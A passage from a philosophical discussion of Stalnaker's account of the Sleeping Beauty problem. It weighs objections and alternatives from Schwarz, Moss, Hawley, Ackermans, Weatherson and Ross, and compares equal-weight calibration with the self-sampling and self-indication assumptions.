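On waking, Beauty knows exactly what her evidence is, but on Sunday she could not have known that she lacked it, because she was unable to think about the possibility it would eliminate. The Monty Hall contestant, by contrast, can think about all three doors before the host opens one. This difference seems enough to defeat the comparison. Weatherson does not offer it as a positive argument for 1/3, and it doesn't show that 1/3 is right, because someone who gains new concepts may calibrate in a way that leaves her credence in heads unchanged.

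### Could Beauty think about Monday on Sunday?

The argument so far depends on Beauty being unable to think about Monday itself, or Monday's waking, before it comes. Schwarz asked in 2008 why she can't. On Sunday she can surely think "Tomorrow is Monday". If "tomorrow" lets her think about that very day, and not just about whichever day comes next, then she already knows on Sunday that the day is a Monday, and she has ruled out both possibilities in which M is false. That leaves "H and M" and "not-H and M" at 1/2 each. Waking rules out nothing more, so the model yields the halfer's answer.

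Stalnaker therefore has to say that on Sunday Beauty knows only a descriptive fact, that whatever day follows this one is a Monday. Schwarz could not find a principle in the 2008 book that explains the restriction. Stalnaker allows Daniels to have a thought about Lingens himself when Daniels calls him "you". He denies that Mach has a belief about Mach when Mach sees the shabby man in the mirror, but he does so to avoid giving Mach contradictory beliefs, and Beauty's case raises no such problem. Schwarz suggests that the difference might be causal, since Lingens has had an effect on Daniels and Monday has had none on Beauty. But Stalnaker doesn't say so, and at one point he seems to require only some "cognitive connection", however weak, between the thinker and the thing.

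The difficulty remains when the point is put in terms of wakings. Beauty is certain on Sunday that she will wake exactly once the next day, so she can think of "tomorrow's waking" as easily as of "tomorrow". The causal suggestion is somewhat more attractive here, because the waking has not happened yet and so cannot have affected her.

Stalnaker could also reply that if Beauty carried her Sunday knowledge over to Monday in the way the objection requires, she would wake up certain that it was Monday, but in the story she cannot tell. She can't recognize today as the day she called "tomorrow". So even if she could think about Monday in advance, she would lose track of it when she woke, and possibilities she had excluded would become open again. This reply preserves her uncertainty about the date, but it weakens the claim that conditionalization explains what happens to her, because conditionalization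 never reopens a possibility.

Schwarz treats the problem about "tomorrow" as part of the dilemma he raises about communication, and he argues that both sides of the dilemma also conflict with conditionalization. Suppose that a thinker knows very few haecceities, perhaps only her own and that of the present time. She is now confident that it isn't raining at this time. Tomorrow she will no longer be able to think about this time, so she will lose that confidence without learning anything about the weather, which is not conditionalization. Suppose instead that she knows the haecceity of everything she can describe. Today she believes that the brightest point in the evening sky is a star, and tomorrow she learns that the brightest point in the morning sky is a planet. Both are Venus, so her new information contradicts her old belief, but she sees no reason to revise it, and so she doesn't conditionalize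 in this case either. To get 1/3, Stalnaker needs Beauty to know enough to think about Monday when she wakes, but not enough to think about it the evening before.

Schwarz corrected his reading in 2015, writing that the position he had criticized "isn't actually Stalnaker's". The question about "tomorrow" still applies, since it depends only on Beauty being able to think about something on Monday that she could not think about on Sunday. Schwarz also still complained that Stalnaker's account of updating "requires difficult feats of 'calibration'".

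### Moss's updating rule

The philosopher Michael Titelbaum argues the point about calibration with a case he calls Roger Foretold. On July 4, Roger knows he will soon go through a long series of sleepings and wakings. Some days later he wakes without knowing which waking it is, sees clouds, and becomes 0.7 confident that it will rain. Titelbaum asks which of Roger's July 4 credences this 0.7 should match. The doctoral thesis *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* explains that Stalnaker's model gives Roger more open possibilities when he wakes than he had on July 4, one for each date on which this waking might fall, but conditionalization can only reduce the number of possibilities. According to the thesis, Stalnaker accepted in 2011 that such cases need something more than conditionalization. Memory loss cannot explain the whole problem, because this might be Roger's first waking, in which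 case he has forgotten nothing. Beauty has likewise forgotten nothing when she wakes on Monday.

In 2012, Sarah Moss proposed a rule that covers these cases. She accepts Stalnaker's condition that a believer never has two open positions in the same world, and she treats updating as a kind of communication in which a person receives information from her earlier self. *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* explains how the rule works.

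1. The person updates as if she had been in a black box since the earlier time. She takes over her old credences in uncentered propositions, and then uses her present views about how she is related to her earlier self to divide each old possibility into finer ones where necessary.
2. She conditionalizes the result on whatever she has actually learned.

For Beauty, the rule starts from her Sunday credences of 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails. She then decides, for each result, how likely it is that one day has passed since Sunday and how likely it is that two have. If she assigns 1/2 to each under both results, she has four possibilities, each with credence 1/4. She then conditionalizes on being awake, which gives a credence of 1/3 in heads. But if she is certain that, given heads, only one day has passed, her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

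Moss makes Stalnaker's calibration an explicit step in a general theory of updating, rather than a special measure for people who lose track of the time. She acknowledges that, as a result, a person's possibilities become finer and finer over a lifetime. The thesis objects that Moss says little about where the conditional credences in the first step come from, and calls her account of them "mysterious". Beauty's answer depends on those credences, so a halfer could follow Moss's rule as faithfully as a thirder.

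## Why the four possibilities should have equal weight

Beauty reaches 1/3 only if she calibrates in a particular way, and some simple algebra shows which part of the calibration matters. Let q be her credence that this waking is on Monday given heads, and let x be her credence that it is on Monday given tails, both before she rules anything out. Heads and tails each start at 1/2, so the four possibilities have these credences:

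- heads and Monday: q/2
- heads and Tuesday: (1 − q)/2
- tails and Monday: x/2
- tails and Tuesday: (1 − x)/2

Her credences in the other three possibilities add up to (1 + q)/2, so when she rules out "heads and Tuesday", her credence in heads becomes q / (1 + q). If she then learns that it is Monday, it becomes q / (q + x). If she learns instead that this is her last waking, it becomes q / (1 + q − x). *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* derives all three formulas, with α and β in place of q and x.

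Stalnaker sets both q and x at 1/2. Lewis's answer corresponds to q = 1 and x = 1/2. Hawley's *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty* (2010) defends another halfer view, on which Beauty should be certain it is Monday whenever she wakes.

| | q | x | Heads on waking | Heads, if it is Monday | Heads, if this is her last waking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stalnaker | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
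| Lewis | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Hawley | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Elga and Lewis agree that the two tails wakings deserve equal credence, but in this model that doesn't affect Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes, because the formula for it doesn't contain x. Her credence depends only on q, and a halfer needs q to be exactly 1. Any lower value puts her credence in heads below 1/2. If q is 3/4, for example, it is 3/7.

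The halfer sets q at 1 because Beauty knows from the rules that she won't wake on Tuesday after heads. *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* objects that, on Lewis's values, she would be certain that she is awake today even on the supposition that today is Tuesday, although she knows that heads would leave her asleep then. This objection is good if her new thought is about a day, because there is a Tuesday whichever way the coin lands, but weaker if her thought is about a waking, because no waking falls on Tuesday after heads. Stalnaker's case for equal weights therefore looks stronger when Beauty is wondering about "today" than about "this waking".

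### Should Beauty be certain that it is Monday?

Hawley combines a thirder's premise with a halfer's. He agrees with Elga that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 given that it is Monday. He also holds that it should be 1/2 when she wakes, since she has neither gained nor lost relevant evidence since Sunday. During the experiment she can be awake after heads only on Monday, so

P(heads) = P(heads given Monday) × P(Monday).

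If both credences in heads are 1/2, P(Monday) must be 1.

On Hawley's view, if the coin lands tails, Beauty will be wrongly certain on Tuesday that it is Monday. He accepts this because the memory erasure gives her the same credences on both days, so she can't be certain of the right day each time. By always believing that it is Monday, she is at least right at the one waking she is sure to have. He compares her doubts to those of a skeptic who says that a vivid dream would feel just like being awake. Most people are still rightly certain that they are awake. The comparison seems weak, because Beauty knows there is an even chance that the researchers will wake her on Tuesday, and most people have no such reason to think they are dreaming.

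The last column of the table shows another problem. If Beauty learns that this is her last waking, she becomes certain of heads. She also becomes certain of heads on Wednesday if she remembers her previous waking and conditionalizes. She was certain that waking was on Monday, so she concludes that the coin landed heads, even if it landed tails.

Hawley also argues that waking does not let Beauty rule anything out. Suppose a poster hangs on the outside of her door. If the coin lands heads, the researchers take it down at midnight on Monday and put it back a day later, while she sleeps. Beauty is certain on Sunday that the poster is on the door, and she stays certain of it whenever she is awake. The poster would be missing on Tuesday after heads, so she can rule out that possibility without using the fact that she is awake. Hawley directs this argument at the philosopher Terence Horgan, who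 also has Beauty weigh four possibilities equally and then conditionalize.

Stalnaker has a reply that may not be open to everyone. On Sunday, "The poster is on the door" expresses a proposition about Sunday. When Beauty wakes, the same sentence expresses a proposition about a different day, which she could not single out before, and she believes it because she is awake. Hawley thinks it is enough that she stays certain of the sentence throughout, even if the information it conveys changes. On Stalnaker's view, though, evidence consists of propositions, and her certainty about Sunday's poster gives her no evidence about today's.

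### Sleeping Ugly

Stalnaker's own argument for equal weights, as Weatherson reports it, uses a second sleeper, Sleeping Ugly. The researchers wake him on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands, and erase his memory of Monday. Like Beauty, he can think about this very waking only once it happens, but he can't infer, as she can, that if the coin landed heads, it is Monday.

Ugly therefore calibrates but eliminates no possibilities afterward, so his credences after reflecting on his situation are the result of calibration alone. Intuitively, he should give 1/4 to each of the four possibilities. If Beauty should calibrate as he does, q is 1/2 and her answer is 1/3.

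A halfer can accept all of this about Ugly and deny that Beauty should copy him, because she knew her own rules before she went to sleep. Ackermans (2024) gives a relevant example in *Sleeping Beauty*. You are unsure whether it is Monday, and someone tosses a coin without showing you the result. He tells you that in a minute he will raise his hand if and only if the coin landed tails or it is Monday. Hearing this rule shouldn't change your credence about the coin or the day. The rule becomes relevant only when he raises his hand. If you had thought Monday and Tuesday equally likely, your credence in heads should then fall to 1/3.

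In this analogy, Beauty's waking corresponds to the raised hand, and knowing the rules gives her no reason to move q away from 1/2 beforehand. The analogy is imperfect because you could have watched the hand stay down, whereas Beauty can't observe herself sleeping through Tuesday.

### Drugs and dreams

Other thirders have tried to make the stage before the elimination a real episode in Beauty's life. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) describes Cian Dorr's variant, in which the researchers wake Beauty on both days. They give her the usual drug after tails and a weaker one after heads, so that after heads her memory of Monday returns a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. During the first minute after waking, she should plausibly give 1/4 to each of the four possibilities. If no memory returns, she rules out "heads and Tuesday" and conditionalizes, giving 1/3 to each of the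 remaining three. Frank Arntzenius uses a similar case.

Darren Bradley objects that this Beauty could have discovered that it was Tuesday after heads, while the original Beauty never could. He concludes that the original Beauty can't conditionalize on its not being Tuesday after heads. Hawley objects instead that when no memory returns, Beauty learns that she is in the original situation, where she ought to be certain that it is Monday. But this assumes his own answer to the original problem.

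Ackermans's more recent variant avoids Bradley's objection. Early on both Monday and Tuesday, Beauty has a lucid dream in which she knows she is dreaming and can reason perfectly well. The researchers wake her later in the day according to the usual rules, so after heads she sleeps through Tuesday. While dreaming, she has no relevant new evidence about the coin, and her credence in heads is still 1/2. She also gives some credence to its being Tuesday after heads, so q is less than 1. When the researchers wake her, she conditionalizes, and her credence in heads falls below 1/2.

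That much doesn't require equal weights. To get exactly 1/3, Ackermans adds that Beauty, while dreaming, should think the two days equally likely and treat the day as independent of the coin toss.

Beauty could never find herself awake on Tuesday after heads, but the fact that nobody could observe a possibility does not seem to prevent someone from ruling it out. In an example from Ackermans, you don't know which day of June it is and give all thirty days equal credence. Someone tosses a fair coin, and if it lands heads on any day but June 1, you will die in five seconds. If you survive, conditionalization lowers your credence in heads from 1/2 to (1/60) / (1/60 + 1/2) = 1/31. A rule that kept it at 1/2, by moving all of your credence in heads to "heads and June 1", would be very hard to believe.

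A halfer can still object that the original Beauty doesn't dream and so never has the earlier credences. Ackermans answers that dreams that occur on both days are no evidence about the coin, so a Beauty who dreams and one who doesn't should agree once they are awake. This seems right if rational credences depend only on evidence. Stalnaker's calibration relies on a similar idea, since he asks what Beauty's credences would be before she takes account of something she in fact learns as soon as she can think about it.

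### Elga's indifference principle

Equal weights may look like an application of the restricted indifference principle that Elga used for the two tails wakings. In 2004, Elga stated the general principle that two centered worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centers are in states that they could not tell apart from the inside. This principle is narrower than the traditional principle of indifference, which covers any possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish.

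Elga's principle doesn't apply in Stalnaker's model, because "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are different worlds. Hawley reports in a note, citing personal communication, that Stalnaker had his own reasons to worry about applying the principle, but Hawley doesn't say what they were.

One could extend the principle to worlds that differ only in which waking is which. For Beauty, this would settle only x, because a tails world contains two wakings that feel the same and a heads world contains only one. It would leave q open, and her credence in heads depends on q. Ugly has two matching wakings whether the coin lands heads or tails, so for him the extended principle gives q = x = 1/2. This explains why Stalnaker needs Ugly, and why the argument depends so heavily on the step from Ugly to Beauty.

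*De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* rejects Elga's principle for another reason. That principle fixes what someone should believe after getting her evidence, whatever her earlier credences were, whereas a Bayesian should derive her later credences from her earlier ones. The thesis instead uses the traditional principle to set q and x beforehand. This approach suits Stalnaker better, because calibration also happens before the elimination. But he would then need to defend a principle notorious for giving different answers when the possibilities are divided differently.

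### Weatherson's objection and Ross's principle

Weatherson accepts the answer 1/3 but thinks Ugly's case doesn't support it. Ugly has no reason to favor any of the four possibilities, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to give them equal credence. Sometimes one has to choose arbitrarily, and Weatherson gives the example of a donor who has no reason to prefer any one of thousands of worthwhile charities. She can't afford a large gift to each, and administrative costs would use up small ones, so if she had to treat them all alike, she would give nothing to any of them.

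Choosing a charity arbitrarily seems easier to defend than choosing a credence that way. But if several calibrations are permissible for Ugly, his case can't show that Beauty's credence must be 1/3.

Weatherson also objects that the reasoning about Ugly extends too far. Jacob Ross considers a class of problems in which a random process determines how many indistinguishable wakings Beauty has. His Generalized Thirder Principle is that on first waking, her credence in each outcome should be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of wakings it produces.

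This principle follows from equal weights. Suppose that the experiment lasts n days, and that outcome i has chance Ch(i) and N(i) wakings. Before Beauty rules anything out, she gives each day under outcome i a credence of Ch(i)/n. When she rules out the days she sleeps through, outcome i keeps Ch(i) × N(i)/n. If the experiment lasts three days, with one waking on heads and three on tails, heads keeps 1/6 and tails keeps 1/2, so her credence in heads is (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/2) = 1/4.

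Trouble arises when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose outcome i has chance 1/2^i and leads to 2^i wakings, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The chances add up to 1, but chance times wakings is 1 for every outcome, so Beauty must give every outcome the same credence. Her credences then add up to infinity if each is above zero, and to zero if each is zero, although she is certain that one of the outcomes occurred. Either way she violates countable additivity, the rule that her credence that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true should equal the sum of her credences in each.

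Ross argues that the standard arguments for 1/3 all lead to this result, and Weatherson regards it as a serious problem for the principle. Stalnaker could restrict equal weights to experiments with finitely many days, like the original. Credence can't be spread equally over infinitely many days even without the coin or the wakings, so the failure may be due to infinite sets of possibilities rather than to Beauty's situation. But the restriction needs a justification, and Ugly still has no reason to favor any day when there are infinitely many.

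### Weatherson's route to the same weights

Weatherson wanted an argument for 1/3 that doesn't lead to Ross's principle. He proposed two conditions on Beauty's credences when she wakes on Monday, both easy to state in terms of q and x.

- "Heads and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" should have equal credence, so q = 1 − x. Otherwise her credence in heads would not return to 1/2 on Wednesday.
- "Heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" should have equal credence, so q = x.

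Together they give q = x = 1/2, Stalnaker's weights, without any appeal to indifference.

To support q = x, Weatherson imagined a time traveler who visits Beauty on Sunday night with a videotape of her Monday waking and tells her when he made it. She can now think about that particular waking, and her credence in heads is apparently still 1/2. She forgets the visit overnight. On Monday, the only relevant information she has lost is that this waking is on a Monday. Weatherson treats losing information as conditionalization in reverse, so her credence in heads on Monday, given that it is Monday, should equal her credence after the visit, 1/2.

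The argument covers only Monday. If Beauty wakes again on Tuesday, she is thinking about a waking that the tape didn't show. Weatherson leaves open what her credences should be on Tuesday. He doesn't assume that they must be the same on both days just because she can't tell the days apart.

Ross replied that this argument leads to his principle too. Weatherson (2013) then withdrew the argument in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty* because it uses "on Sunday" for two different times. Before the visit, Beauty's credence in heads is certainly 1/2, but she can't yet think about the waking. She can think about it after the tape, but a tape from the future may be evidence about the coin, so assuming that her credence is still 1/2 is close to assuming the conclusion.

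He offered two replacements. One is close to Elga's argument about a toss on Monday night, except that nobody has to tell Beauty the day. A follower of Lewis can object to it as Lewis objected to Elga.

The other replacement comes from Titelbaum. The researchers use a room of a different color for each waking, and Monday's room is red, though Beauty doesn't know this on Sunday. On Sunday, she has credence 1/2 in heads given that the Monday room is red, because she is sure to wake on Monday in a room of some color. When she wakes and sees red walls, she learns only that one of her wakings is in a red room. This follows from the Monday room being red, so her credence in heads given that the Monday room is red stays at 1/2. Now that she can see the walls, "it is Monday" is equivalent to "the Monday room is red".

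Weatherson's argument requires Beauty's thought about "the waking in a red room" on Sunday to be the same as her thought about "this waking" on Monday. To meet this requirement, he individuates thoughts by ways of thinking about a thing, and he now calls his earlier talk of haecceities misleading. The argument also needs no calibration, because Beauty conditionalizes on a possibility she could describe all along. Stalnaker could welcome the conclusion as independent support for his answer, though the argument doesn't use his explanation of why her credence changes.

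Weatherson's conditions avoid Ross's principle. In the version with one waking after heads and three after tails, they allow Beauty to give 1/5 to heads, 1/5 to tails on Monday, 2/5 to tails on Tuesday and 1/5 to tails on Wednesday. There is no particular reason to choose this distribution. The conditions use the coin's chances to constrain Beauty's credences about the first and last wakings, but not the middle one, so they settle the original problem but not the longer one.

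### When there is no earlier credence

Ross's principle closely resembles a rule from the wider literature on what people can infer from their own existence. Nick Bostrom distinguishes two assumptions in that literature. The self-sampling assumption says that one should reason as if one were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption says that one's own existence is a reason to favor hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number.

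Both assumptions can be stated in terms of wakings. If only wakings in the experiment count, self-sampling by itself keeps heads at 1/2 and gives each tails waking 1/4, which is Lewis's distribution. Self-indication doubles the weight of tails relative to heads, because tails brings two wakings, so it gives heads 1/3. Equal weights therefore match self-indication here and, by the general formula above, whenever the number of days is finite. This agreement doesn't make self-indication part of Stalnaker's view, because his Beauty doesn't treat her existence as evidence for more wakings. She starts from credences she had on Sunday and eliminates a possibility.

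The difference matters in cases without a Sunday, where the person has no earlier credences to calibrate. Suppose that one person comes into existence if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, each in a separate room with no memories, and that one of them wonders how the coin landed. Self-indication gives heads a probability of 1/3, and self-sampling gives it 1/2.

She could pretend that she had once given heads a credence of 1/2, matching the coin's chance, and calibrate from there. If two rooms exist however the coin lands, she can ask whether this room is the first or the second, treat the four combinations of coin result and room as equally likely, and rule out the one in which this room is empty. Her credence in heads is then 1/3. But if she asks about herself instead of the room, she has to rule out a possibility in which she doesn't exist, and it is hard to see how much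 credence she should have given to that.

*De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* avoids the difficulty by giving every agent a fixed set of prior credences over all centered worlds. At any time, the agent finds her credences by conditionalizing those priors on her total evidence, so she doesn't need to have held an earlier opinion. Stalnaker could adopt a similar approach using worlds instead of centered worlds. He would then have to say what prior credence a thinker should give to singular propositions about things she has never encountered, but his explanation of Beauty's change of mind starts from the claim that on Sunday she has no credence in such propositions.
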